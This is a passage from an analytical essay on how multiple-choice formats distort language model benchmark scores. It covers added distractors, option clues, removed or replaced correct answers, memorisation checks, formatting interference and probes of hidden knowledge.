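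After correcting for chance, the loss was larger on harder material. On clinical cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, GPT-5.2's raw accuracy fell from 90.0% with two options to 78.5% with four, and its chance-corrected accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.71. On MedQA, the same increase in options lowered its chance-corrected accuracy only from 0.91 to 0.90. The wrong answers to a difficult clinical case are probably harder to reject, so each additional one brings a greater risk of error. Adding wrong answers can therefore still make current models less accurate, though raw scores exaggerate the loss.

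### One hundred options

In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, Nahyun Lee and Guijin Son extended the list much further. The model sees a list of Korean sentences, exactly one of which has a spelling or spacing error, and has to reply with the number of that sentence. Lee and Son kept a sentence only if three spell checkers agreed on whether it was correct.

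The study used 30 sentences with errors as targets and tested each with 4, 10, 20, 50 and 100 options. Each target had 1,000 trials at each length, and every trial used newly drawn distractors in a new order. The distractors came from the lower two of four difficulty levels in the easy condition and from all four in the full condition. The levels were based on an automatic score that depended mainly on sentence length and grammatical complexity.

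To measure how much of a model's score survives in the longest list, Lee and Son defined a Bubble Index:

Bubble Index = 1 − (chance-corrected accuracy with 100 options / chance-corrected accuracy with 4 options)

A value of 0 means nothing was lost, and a value near 1 means almost everything was. The table shows accuracy with 4 and 100 options, along with the index for the full pool. The last three models are from Korean companies.

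| Model | Easy pool: 4 → 100 | Full pool: 4 → 100 | Bubble Index, full pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 100.0% → 99.0% | 98.8% → 85.7% | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.5% → 98.1% | 97.3% → 71.7% | 0.26 |
| A.X 4.0 | 97.7% → 95.1% | 89.0% → 56.6% | 0.34 |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 98.9% → 80.0% | 92.6% → 21.2% | 0.77 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 99.8% → 71.4% | 81.2% → 14.0% | 0.82 |

Lee and Son argue that shortcuts, such as eliminating options, can inflate scores on short lists, and that a long list removes this inflation. The long list does separate models that score similarly with four options. HyperCLOVA X Think beat A.X 4.0 by nearly 4 points with four options but lost to it by 35 with a hundred. However, a model can have a large Bubble Index without using any shortcut.

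If every distractor has the same small chance of being chosen over the correct answer, the expected score with 100 options is the four-option score to the 33rd power, because there are 99 distractors instead of three. For Gemini 3 Pro this gives about 67%, and a Bubble Index of 0.32. Both figures are calculated from the published four-option score; Lee and Son do not report them. The model scored 85.7% with 100 options (82.7% in one of the paper's appendix tables). This is much higher than the assumption predicts, so the drop is not evidence that the four-option score was inflated.

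Gemini 3 Pro probably did better than the prediction because the targets weren't equally difficult. If all of its four-option errors came from five of the 30 targets, it would miss each of those about 7% of the time with four options and 91% of the time with a hundred. It would still get the other 25 right, for an overall score of 85%. The real errors probably didn't follow this exact pattern, but the targets did differ a lot. The published confidence interval across targets, 77% to 94% after chance correction, implies a standard deviation of about 24 points between targets.

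The same two predictions can be calculated for the other experiments with plausible distractors:

| Model and test | Score on shortest list | Predicted on longest: guessing | Predicted on longest: equal chance of error per distractor | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, MedQA, 2 → 5 options | 95.5% | 92.8% | 83.2% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.2, clinical cases, 2 → 4 options | 90.0% | 85.0% | 72.9% | 78.5% |
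| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU-Pro, 2 → 10 options | 81.9% | 67.4% | 16.5% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Korean full pool, 4 → 100 options | 98.8% | 98.4% | 67% | 85.7% |
| EXAONE 4.0, Korean full pool, 4 → 100 options | 81.2% | 75.2% | 0.1% | 14.0% |

Every measured score lies between the two predictions. The MMLU-Pro and MedQA results are closer to the guessing prediction, and EXAONE's is closer to the other. A developer who adds options to a benchmark therefore can't know in advance how far scores should fall if the model's knowledge stays the same. The drop depends on how easily the new wrong answers are mistaken for the right one and how unevenly the errors are spread over the items.

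### The shift to early positions

EXAONE and HyperCLOVA X also chose sentences near the top of the list far too often. With 100 options from the full pool, EXAONE chose one of the first ten about 41% of the time and HyperCLOVA X about 63%, although the target was there only about 10% of the time. The Gemini models had almost no such preference, even when they were wrong.

Lee and Son interpret the shift as a fallback, in which a model that can't identify the error ignores the content and picks an early option. This alone wouldn't lower the score, because a blind guess is right one time in a hundred even if it's always among the first ten sentences. But accuracy also fell by about 5 points for EXAONE and 7 for HyperCLOVA X with each tenth of the list that the target moved down. Position therefore affected answers that the models could otherwise have got right.

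Another explanation is that the model picks the first sentence that looks wrong. If it mistakes a correct sentence for an error, it never reaches a target further down. A model that made this mistake with 7% of correct sentences, and always recognised the target when it reached it, would score 14% with 100 options, as EXAONE did. It would give a bit more than half of its answers in the first ten positions. The fit is loose, since such a model would score 90% with four options, while EXAONE scored 81%. Still, stopping too early could produce both the concentration of answers near the top and the lower accuracy further down, even if the model never decides to guess.

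### Is the prompt just too long?

A list of 100 sentences makes a long prompt, and length alone might lower accuracy. Lee and Son tested this by adding irrelevant text before or after the question. They used Korean prose about astronomy, an English translation of it, rows of symbols and a meaningless numbered list. In the full condition, the padding lengthened the average four-option prompt from 285 tokens to between 1,900 and 2,700. The average for an unpadded 100-option prompt was 3,084.

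Performance stayed largely stable for most models, so length isn't the main cause of the fall. Gemini 3 Pro's 100-option score in the full pool varied by only about 6 points across the kinds and placements of padding. HyperCLOVA X was the clear exception, as English prose lowered its 100-option score in the easy pool by as much as 48 points, while the meaningless list lowered it by only 2. Something about the English text caused the larger drop, which a short-list score would not have revealed.

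Padding doesn't reproduce everything that makes a long list difficult, because a model can ignore a paragraph about astronomy but has to consider each of the 100 sentences. The easy pool is a better control because it keeps the 100 candidates but makes them easier to reject. Gemini 3 Pro lost 1 point with the easy pool, compared with 13 with the full pool. EXAONE lost 28 points even with the easy pool, which suggests that it has trouble with long lists as well as with difficult sentences.

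### Absurd and plausible distractors

A person needs no more biology to answer a question when city names are added to the list of answers. Apart from the effects of fewer lucky guesses and of shuffling, a drop in accuracy therefore measures how well the model compares the right candidates and reports the matching label, which are decoding skills rather than knowledge of biology.

Adding plausible wrong answers changes what knowledge a question requires. In the Korean test, each additional sentence is in effect another spelling question, because the model has to recognise that the sentence is correct. A model can know why the target is wrong and still fail because it doesn't know the spacing rule in sentence 62. Likewise, a doctor who can tell the right drug from three others may be unable to tell it from a fourth. The lower score then reflects a real gap in knowledge, but not necessarily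 one that the shorter item was supposed to test. It would be misleading to say that the model knew less with 100 options, or that its four-option score was false.

Long lists of plausible distractors test a model's ability to handle long lists as well as its ability to reject plausible wrong answers, so a drop in accuracy can reflect both. Researchers could estimate how much each contributes by testing the same items twice with the same number of options, once with absurd distractors and once with plausible ones, and shuffling the options in both versions. The easy and full Korean pools come close to this comparison, though even the easy sentences require some knowledge of spelling.

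Plausible distractors can also turn out to be correct, as some did in MMLU-Pro. When Guo, Ge and colleagues had a language model write new distractors for 5,000 MedQA questions, an automatic check found that 222 of the questions had candidates that meant the same as the right answer. For example, "Thiamine" appeared as a distractor where the right answer was "Vitamin B1".

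## Taking away the options or the correct answer

Adding wrong answers to a list leaves the right one in it, along with any clues that give it away. Removing all the options, or only the correct one, shows how much a model depends on what was removed. With no options, the model has to produce the answer itself. If only the correct option is missing, it has to notice that.

### Clues in the options

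Option length is a strong clue to the correct answer in WMDP-bio. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always picking the longest option scores 46%. Ivanov and Volkov's rewrites leave this clue in place, because pairing questions doesn't change their options and an added city name is rarely the longest.

O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of small language models, then checked whether the models had still learned it. Their unfiltered model scored only about 50% on WMDP-bio. A filtered model could have come close to that by learning to pick long answers, so they wanted a test on which such shortcuts don't work.

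The first of the two versions of the test keeps the multiple-choice format but leaves out 405 items that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. Three models guessing independently would all be right on only about 20 of the 1,273 items.

The other is a fill-in version, or cloze test, with 1,076 items. The prompt doesn't list the options. Instead, a script places each candidate answer after the question in turn and measures the probability the model assigns to it, corrected for length. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. O'Brien and colleagues left out items that make no sense without a list, such as those that include "All of the above."

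The filtered models scored at about chance on the fill-in version. When O'Brien and colleagues tampered with the models' internal activations to bring out hidden knowledge, multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far but fill-in scores did not. They suspect that the tampering produced general shortcuts for answering multiple-choice questions. The fill-in version can also miss facts that a model has learned, because the model may still assign a low probability to the official wording of the answer.

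Models can pick up subtler clues than length. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) gave three strong models only the options from medical exam questions. The models scored 37–52%, compared with 25% for guessing.

A model that answers correctly from the options alone is not always cheating. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a list containing styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, which takes no relevant knowledge, or it might infer that the missing question is probably about recycling and answer that.

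Clues in the answer options can also raise every model's score without changing how the models rank. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) tested models on 820 common-sense questions arranged so that those clues would not help, and found that no model's rank dropped much.

### Seeing the options before reasoning

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared 27 models' answers with and without options on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. It reports that all models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when given the options before reasoning. OpenAI's o3, whose size is not public, scored 77% without options, so it can't have gained that much.

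Raman and colleagues subtract the gain expected from guessing:

exploitation = (accuracy with options − 1/n) − accuracy without options × (1 − 1/n)

Exploitation is a model's measured multiple-choice score minus the score predicted if it answered the questions it knows and guessed on the rest. A question counts as known only if the model can answer it without options. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly without options should score 70% with four options. If it scores 92%, its exploitation is 22 points. Nearly every model scored higher than this prediction.

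A model could also reach a slightly wrong answer and then choose the nearest option. This accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

The marking could be part of the problem too, because a script compared each free answer with the official one and may have rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. To allow for this, Raman and colleagues had models reason without the options, then showed them the list and had them pick a letter immediately. They counted a question as correct if either the free answer or the letter was right. They also subtracted the score each model could achieve using the options alone. All but one of the models in this comparison still did better when they saw the options from the start.

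The options therefore seem to help models reason, for example by letting them try each candidate answer in an equation. That is a real ability, but models can't use it on open questions, which come with no candidates to try. When models finished reasoning before they saw the options, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how well they answered open questions.

Harder distractors don't reliably stop models from using the options to find the answer. After correction for chance, most models got less from the options alone on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, but reasoning models still got more from MMLU-Pro's options than other models got from MMLU's. According to the ICML 2026 conference summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, the wrong option a model picks is often misleading about its actual mistake. Counting how often models choose city names could therefore show that the added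 options attract errors, but it wouldn't necessarily show why.

### Grading free answers

A script can compare numbers, but it can't reliably tell that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) uses a second language model, which sees the official answer and decides whether the free-form answer matches it. The second model doesn't need to know how to answer the question itself. Even a model with 4 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with human graders, while much stronger models did worse when they had to judge answers without the official one.

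Human graders marked free answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond questions that were specific enough to have one correct answer. Scores were lower than with options, leaving room for improvement on benchmarks that had looked saturated. Several models also changed rank significantly. Ranks hardly moved on the 820 common-sense questions, which blocked clues but still let models compare the options. The free-answer format also removes the chance to compare options, which some models evidently depend on more than others.

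### Two medical studies that disagree

The size of the drop depends heavily on how researchers set up the open questions. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 12 models on 2,576 medical exam questions, with and without answer options. Without the options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least 23 points. In Cocchieri and colleagues' experiments, three strong models lost only 4 to 5 points, and three small ones improved.

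Both studies include the same two open-weight models from OpenAI, so their results on these models can be compared directly. Nananukul and Kejriwal report the larger one outside their main group of 12. MedMCQA uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

| Model and benchmark | With options: Cocchieri | With options: Nananukul | Open: Cocchieri | Open: Nananukul |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
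| GPT-OSS-120B, MedQA | 91.8% | 90.6% | 89.6% | 68.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MedMCQA | 76.6% | 75.5% | 69.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MedQA | 85.8% | 85.3% | 83.9% | 62.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MedMCQA | 70.8% | 68.8% | 65.2% | 34.5% |

The two studies' scores differ by at most 2 points when the models see options, but by 21 to 31 points on open answers. The models' knowledge can't explain the larger gap.

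The choice of questions explains some of the difference. Cocchieri and colleagues rewrote the items as open questions and dropped those that depend on their options, which left about 3,000 of MedMCQA's 4,183 items. Nananukul and Kejriwal just removed the options. One of their items reads "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", which nobody can answer without the options. But the choice of questions can't explain much of the difference on MedQA, where Cocchieri and colleagues kept all but 14 of the 1,273 items.

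Marking probably matters more when the options are removed. Cocchieri and colleagues had a language model match each free answer to one of the original four options. A vague answer could earn full credit if the right option was the closest, so the list still helped the model being tested. Nananukul and Kejriwal's marker compared each answer only with the official one. An outside veterinarian agreed with 49 of 50 marking decisions, including all 25 rejections, so the low scores don't seem to come from marking errors.

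The models also seem to have reasoned less in Nananukul and Kejriwal's open test. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, used about 1,800 tokens per question with options and about 200 without, counting both the prompt and the reply. The questions average 82 words, so 200 tokens leave little room for written reasoning. Part of the difference may come from a longer prompt in the multiple-choice test. Still, the three models with the largest drops in accuracy also had the largest drops in token use. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical models rely more on the options, but these models may have lost accuracy because they wrote out less reasoning.

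Removing the options therefore lowers strong models' scores in both studies, but the 31-point loss is a poor estimate of how much the options themselves contribute.

### Replacing the correct answer

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, kept the list but replaced the right option. The insulin item from the beginning becomes:

```
Which of these organs produces insulin?
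0 - Liver
1 - None of the other answers
2 - Spleen
3 - Kidney
Reply only with "ANSWER: " and one digit.
```

The right reply is still "ANSWER: 1", but the word "Pancreas" is gone. The model can reach that answer by recalling the pancreas and noticing that it's missing, or by ruling out the other three organs.

Accuracy on the English version of MMLU fell by an average of 57% in relative terms. Across MMLU and a private set of Spanish university entrance questions, each in English and Spanish, the drops ranged from 10% to 93%. The table shows some of the results on English MMLU:

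| Model | Original | Right option replaced | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 17% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| Llama-3-70B | 78% | 30% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% |

In *WiCkeD*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) replaced a randomly chosen option with "None of the above", so in a four-option item the new option is correct about a quarter of the time. Accuracy fell by 12.1 points on average across 18 open models, with losses between 7.2 and 19.7 points.

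This result is broadly consistent with the 57% drop, although it looks much milder. In the experiment by Sánchez Salido and colleagues, scores on English MMLU fell by an average of 36 percentage points. If a model lost 36 points on a quarter of the items and nothing on the others, its overall score would fall by 9 points.

Neither rewrite works on every item. If "None of the other answers" replaces Jupiter in the planet item, Neptune has the shortest day of the remaining planets. A model that knows all the day lengths would pick Neptune, and the script would mark it wrong.

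Elhady and colleagues classified about 20% of MMLU items as having a best answer instead of a single correct one, and left these unchanged. Sánchez Salido and colleagues removed questions they considered incompatible with the new option, but kept about 95% of the test set. As many as one in seven of the items Sánchez Salido and colleagues rewrote may therefore have a wrong or debatable marked answer. This would lower even a perfect model's score, but it can't account for a drop of more than half.

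### Does the drop show memorisation?

Sánchez Salido and colleagues argue that a model can't answer the new items from memory, because nothing connects "None of the other answers" to the question. They conclude that the models with the largest drops probably rely most on memorisation. This reasoning has several problems.

A model that had memorised "Pancreas" as the answer, without understanding anything about insulin, could notice that the word was missing from the new list and choose "None". So failing to choose "None" doesn't show that a model's earlier answer came from memory.

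GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 9% is also far below the 25% it would get by guessing, so a lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain it. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned that "none of the others" is usually wrong. That seems right, but a general tendency to avoid that option is not evidence that the model has memorised these questions.

Their private questions test for memorisation more directly, because models can't have memorised them. Accuracy on these still fell by about 50%, compared with 57% on MMLU. Memorised items could explain some of the 7-point difference, but so could differences in subject and difficulty. In both sets, the average drop was slightly larger for the translated version, contrary to the paper's abstract. If memorisation were important, the drop should have been smaller, because models are less likely to have seen the translated questions.

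Results from Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that models often know the answer to a question but still get it wrong when the options leave it out. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84.6% of their medical questions correctly without any options. It scored 55.2% when the options included "None of the provided options" in place of the right answer. It therefore answered at least 29% of the questions correctly without options but incorrectly when the right answer was replaced. Lenient marking of the free answers could have inflated this figure, but probably doesn't account for all of it.

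When Cocchieri and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick out the three wrong options, with the right one still in the list, it scored 82.2%, only 7 points lower than on the ordinary questions. This test doesn't isolate the ability to reject options, because a model can find the right answer and list the others. But the result suggests that most of the difficulty comes from the missing answer rather than from the unusual task.

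Written reasoning helps some models notice that the answer is missing. In Elhady and colleagues' test on MMLU and related benchmarks, two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models lost only 1.4 to 2.5 points when they reasoned in writing. But written reasoning hardly changed the average loss across all the models tested, because other models still lost much more. In Sánchez Salido and colleagues' experiment, which did not ask for written reasoning, the two reasoning models had the smallest relative drops on English MMLU.

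So the drop measures how readily a model rejects a whole list. This matters in practice, since a doctor might give a chatbot four possible diagnoses that are all wrong. But the drop is weak evidence about how the model got the original items right.

### Questions a model can reconstruct

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for memorised questions more directly. They showed each model only the four options and asked it to write the question. Another language model judged whether the written question tested the same thing as the original. Success rates ranged from 9.3% to 26.8%.

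Models did better on the questions they could reconstruct than on the rest. The gap in average accuracy was 7.4 points with answer options (88.4% against 81.0%) and 14.5 points without them (62.9% against 48.4%). At first sight, this suggests that models have memorised part of the test and that memory matters more when they aren't given options.

Most of the evidence in the paper's supplement suggests that the models inferred the missing questions from the options rather than recalling them from training. Two runs of another language model rated 120 of the successful reconstructions. They judged that 107 could be inferred from the options and textbook knowledge, and found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. For example, if the options are four thyroid drugs, a model with some medical knowledge can make a good guess at the question. In a separate test, naming the benchmark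 did not help models complete the text of its questions.

Some questions are likely to be easier than others both to answer and to reconstruct. To control for this, Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question. Models that could reconstruct the question had 1.07 times the odds of answering it correctly compared with models that could not, which is indistinguishable from no advantage.

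The gap in percentage points between reconstructable questions and the others doubles without options, mostly because scores with options are closer to 100%, which leaves less room for a gap. With options, models gave about 7.6 right answers for each wrong one on reconstructable questions and 4.3 on the others. Without options, the figures were 1.7 and 0.94. The first figure is about 1.8 times the second in both cases.

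Leaving out every reconstructable question would lower the average multiple-choice score only from 82.3% to 81.0%. This doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model may remember which answer follows a question without being able to reconstruct the question from the options. But the 7.4-point and 14.5-point gaps are not good evidence that memorised questions inflate the scores.

### Inflated scores and hidden knowledge

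Whether a multiple-choice score is inflated depends on what people use it for. Raman and colleagues cite an analysis of real chatbot conversations in which only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple choice. Their results and the free answers on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond are strong evidence that scores with options overstate how well models answer ordinary questions. The 46% from picking the longest answer on WMDP-bio is inflation no matter what the score is used for.

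However, some of the benefit of seeing the options reflects partial knowledge. A person who can't name a drug but recognises it in a list knows more than someone who can do neither. Free-response scoring gives no credit for recognition, so it can understate what a model has learned.

The "none of the others" results point towards knowledge that a multiple-choice test fails to show, at least for models like Gemini 2.5 Flash that can give the answer unaided. Cocchieri and colleagues argue that even ordinary multiple choice underestimates small models. Three small medical models did better on open questions:

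| Model | With options | Open answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 65.4% | 72.0% |
| MediPhi-3.8B | 62.6% | 72.1% |
| MedGemma-4B | 64.6% | 69.9% |

Distractors may have misled these models, or the models may have had trouble with the format. Their scores fell by another 15 to 24 points when they had to select the wrong options, so they don't handle unusual instructions well.

But the evidence for hidden knowledge is weaker than it looks in the table. Qwen3-32B, which matched the free answers to options, is much larger than these three models and might have matched vague answers to the correct option. People agreed with 95.5% of its matches in a sample of 300, which limits the size of this effect but doesn't rule out a few percentage points. MedGemma 4B also scored 78.8% with options in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, well above its open-answer score in either study. Its low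 multiple-choice score in *ReMedQA* may therefore be specific to that test's set-up.

Open answers could also make paired-question experiments more informative. If researchers paired only questions that the model also answers correctly without options, lucky guesses and clues such as answer length could explain few of the failures. Unreliable recall and trouble with decoding would then be the main possible explanations.

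## Separating recall from decoding

Smaller models scored below 10% on the rewritten MMLU, which combines pairs with ten-option lists. Ivanov and Volkov suggest that these models can't decode paired questions at all. Putting the answers in the prompt would test this, because a model that can't decode the format should still fail. The closest test uses news stories instead of benchmark questions.

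### Supplying the answers

In the 2024 batch experiments, models lost accuracy when they had to list the numbers of the texts under each label instead of writing one label per text. To test whether listing numbers caused the drop, Wang and colleagues ran a control on AGNews, a set of news stories labeled Business, Sports, World or Sci/Tech. They replaced each story with its correct label and asked the models which lines contained each label. All seven models did much better than on the real stories. Llama-3 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored at or near 100% with anywhere from 5 to 100 lines.

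The same three models could also classify the stories. The table shows their accuracy with ten stories per prompt, when one reply covered all four labels:

| Model | One label per story | Numbers listed under each label | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 86.7% | 79.2% | 0.91 |
| Llama-3 70B | 86.8% | 76.2% | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5 | 86.4% | 68.3% | 0.79 |

GPT-3.5 classified 86% of stories correctly and listed supplied labels perfectly. If classifying and listing were independent steps, it should have scored about 86% on the combined task. It scored 68%, so it lost accuracy when it had to use both skills together.

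This is a problem for any simple choice between "the model doesn't know" and "the model can't decode". The formula for the joint score, d·p² plus lucky guesses, assumes that the decoding rate d stays the same whether or not the model also has to find the answers. A format-only control measures d when the model doesn't have to find them, and d may be lower when it does. A perfect score on the control therefore doesn't show that the remaining loss comes from recall. Blaming recall would be wrong for AGNews, because the models labelled the stories more accurately when they could write one label per line.

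As with mixed benchmarks, Wang and colleagues blame a lack of true understanding, but a narrower explanation also fits the data. To list the Business stories, a model has to decide each story's topic without writing it down, then output only the numbers of the Business stories. It may understand every story but lose track of some of these decisions.

Replacing a story with a single word weakens the control because it turns the task into a search for matching words and makes the prompt much shorter. Keeping the story and printing the label beside it would have been a closer comparison.

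### Formatting instructions on ordinary questions

If following a format and answering a question interfere with each other, adding a formatting instruction should lower scores on ordinary benchmark questions too. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, tested this with 90 instructions that a script can check, such as writing only in capitals, avoiding commas or ending with a given phrase. Each prompt contained one instruction, one question and a reminder to follow the formatting. The table shows accuracy without and with the instruction. TriviaQA consists of open-ended factual questions.

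| Task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 88.8 → 88.9 | 92.2 → 91.5 | 91.1 → 90.7 |
| MMLU | 82.2 → 76.5 | 77.8 → 68.4 | 81.1 → 71.3 |
| GSM8K | 93.3 → 85.9 | 87.8 → 84.4 | 94.4 → 83.3 |

MMLU accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points, while TriviaQA accuracy hardly changed. Taken at face value, this suggests that formatting instructions don't affect factual recall but do interfere with something else, such as comparing options or calculating.

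But the marking differed between the tasks. A TriviaQA reply counted as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it, regardless of case. For MMLU, the script looked for a phrase like "The answer is (C)" and then for the first capital letter from A to D. Twelve of the 90 instructions required a reply entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case. In "THE ANSWER IS C", the first capital letter from A to D is the A of "ANSWER". If the script did no better than chance on those 12 instructions, a model that would otherwise score 80% would lose about 7 points without giving any more wrong answers. The paper's description of the script is too brief to tell whether this happened.

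The samples were also small. The scores without formatting seem to come from 90 questions each, so their sampling error is about 4 points. All three models did worse on MMLU, but they answered the same questions, so their results aren't independent. I consider the MMLU result only suggestive.

The abstract's most dramatic figure is o4-mini's fall from 93% to 27% on GSM8K, which compares one problem without formatting to three problems with it. When both conditions use one problem, the score falls from 93% to 86%.

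Mittal also tested the reverse, adding an MMLU question to prompts that already asked for a piece of formatted writing. The share of replies that followed the format fell by 4 points for o4-mini, 12 for DeepSeek and 3 for Llama. Models often kept to the format in one part of the reply and dropped it in the other. This is less likely in a reply as short as "ANSWER: 21", but it would still make sense to score format and correctness separately for paired questions, as Mittal did. A model that replies "Jupiter and pancreas" has answered both questions correctly in the wrong format, and with a single score, this would look the same as two wrong answers.

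### Writing the answers down

Mittal's models wrote about 300 tokens per reply to an MMLU question, which gave them room to reason, but the two-digit format removes that room. A language model computes each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. It can draw on anything it has already written, but it has to work out everything else within that pass. To reply "21", it must choose Jupiter, choose the pancreas, find both labels and put them in order, with at most one digit already written. The combined-option format is stricter because the letter J depends on both answers, and the model can't write down a partial result first.

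If the model can first write "Jupiter, pancreas", it only has to look up the labels. Written steps should therefore fix failures to decode or combine answers, but they can't supply a fact the model never learned.

No published experiment seems to have compared paired benchmark questions with and without written steps. Wang and colleagues came close with their listing task. They showed each model a worked example in which the answer first labels ten texts, one per line, and then lists the numbers. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks for five of the seven models:

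| Model | Listing, no steps | Listing, with steps | One label per text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 78.8% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3 70B | 72.9% | 79.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.7% | 66.3% | 71.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65.1% | 58.4% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | 62.4% | 59.0% | 73.3% |

On average, the steps helped only slightly and the gap remained, as Wang and colleagues report, but for the two strongest models it almost disappeared. This is what one would expect if those models had trouble combining decisions they hadn't written down. The close match is partly luck, because differences on individual benchmarks partly offset each other. With steps, GPT-4 was still 5 points below its one-label-per-text score on sentiment and about 3 points above it on two other benchmarks. The smaller models may have struggled to follow the longer example.

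Writing out steps also improves recall, so a gain from it doesn't prove that decoding was the problem. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning helps models answer factual questions that need no intermediate steps, including some they could almost never answer without it. It identifies two causes. Extra tokens give the model more computation whatever they contain, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), reasoning recovered 40–65% of facts that models had stored but only 5–15% of facts they had not. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones.

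If writing out steps restores a model's paired score, the steps may have improved its recall rather than its decoding. Comparing the gain on pairs with the gain on the same items asked alone would help distinguish the two, since better recall should raise both scores. Researchers could also have the model write only its two chosen answers in words, followed by the digits. "Jupiter, pancreas, ANSWER: 12" would then be a decoding error, while "Jupiter, liver, ANSWER: 20" would be a wrong choice correctly reported.

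Tests that forbid written reasoning have problems too. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that the model Kimi-K2.5 scored 79% when it reasoned about whether a text was positive or negative, and 3% when told to answer directly. The paper concludes that the model can't produce correct answers without reasoning, and it tried three wordings of the direct prompt to rule out a format problem. But guessing at random between two options should score about 50%, so it's more likely that the scoring script found no usable answer in most replies. A format-only control, such as asking the model to reply with just the word "positive", could have checked this.

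Newer models may need less writing, if they can do more of the work within a single pass.

### Reading the answer inside the model

Researchers can also look for the answer in the model's internal activity. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from those numbers, such as which option is correct. If a probe predicts the correct option when the model's reply is wrong, the model may have had the information but failed to express it.

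In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained probes on hidden states from just before a model names its option. The table shows the accuracy of two models on some of the 11 datasets, with the probe's gain over the model in brackets. TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, and BBQ-Age covers stereotypes about age.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
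| --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | 58.8% (+21.3) | 56.7% (+19.6) |
| BBQ-Age | 83.2% (+9.3) | 59.9% (+29.3) |
| GSM8K, as multiple choice | 47.8% (+2.5) | 32.6% (+4.1) |
| MMLU humanities | 59.9% (+2.6) | 58.6% (+3.4) |
| MMLU social sciences | 78.8% (+0.2) | 74.0% (−0.6) |
| MMLU science and maths | 65.2% (+0.2) | 54.7% (+0.2) |

The gap is large on questions about misconceptions and stereotypes but close to zero on most knowledge questions. So when these models get an ordinary MMLU question wrong, a probe usually can't find the right answer either.

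The probe and Qwen could differ on more individual questions than the small net gains suggest. On MMLU humanities, they chose the same option 78.5% of the time. The probe could therefore have been right and Qwen wrong on as many as 12% of all questions, with the reverse on 9%. Some of those differences would be due to chance.

The main objection to probes is that they may learn the answers themselves. A probe sees the correct options during training, so it may pick up a regularity in the dataset instead of reading what the model knows. In BBQ, for example, the right answer to about half of the questions is "undetermined". Llama chose that option 13–27% of the time, while the probes chose it 38–51% of the time. A probe could improve a great deal just by learning that "undetermined" is often right.

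Park and colleagues find that the probe's advantage appears only after the middle layers, so it doesn't come from the surface wording alone. However, a feature such as "this option declines to answer" might also become easy to read in the middle layers.

They also altered the hidden states to move the model's choice towards the probe's. Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the probe's 76.3%. This shows that the hidden states influence the answer, but not that the model already knew it. The alteration feeds the probe's choice into the model, so accuracy would rise even if the probe had learned the answers from its training data.

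Transfer between datasets is better evidence, since a regularity specific to one dataset shouldn't help on another. Most transfers had little success, but the transfer from TruthfulQA to BBQ-Age gives modest support for a shared signal. Probes trained on TruthfulQA raised agreement between probe and model on BBQ-Age by 5.7 points, even though the two datasets use different labels and numbers of options.

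A probe that learned answers itself would make the gap look larger, so the objection weakens the evidence from the large gaps but not from MMLU, where there is hardly any gap. The probe could still miss knowledge that a simple classifier can't extract.

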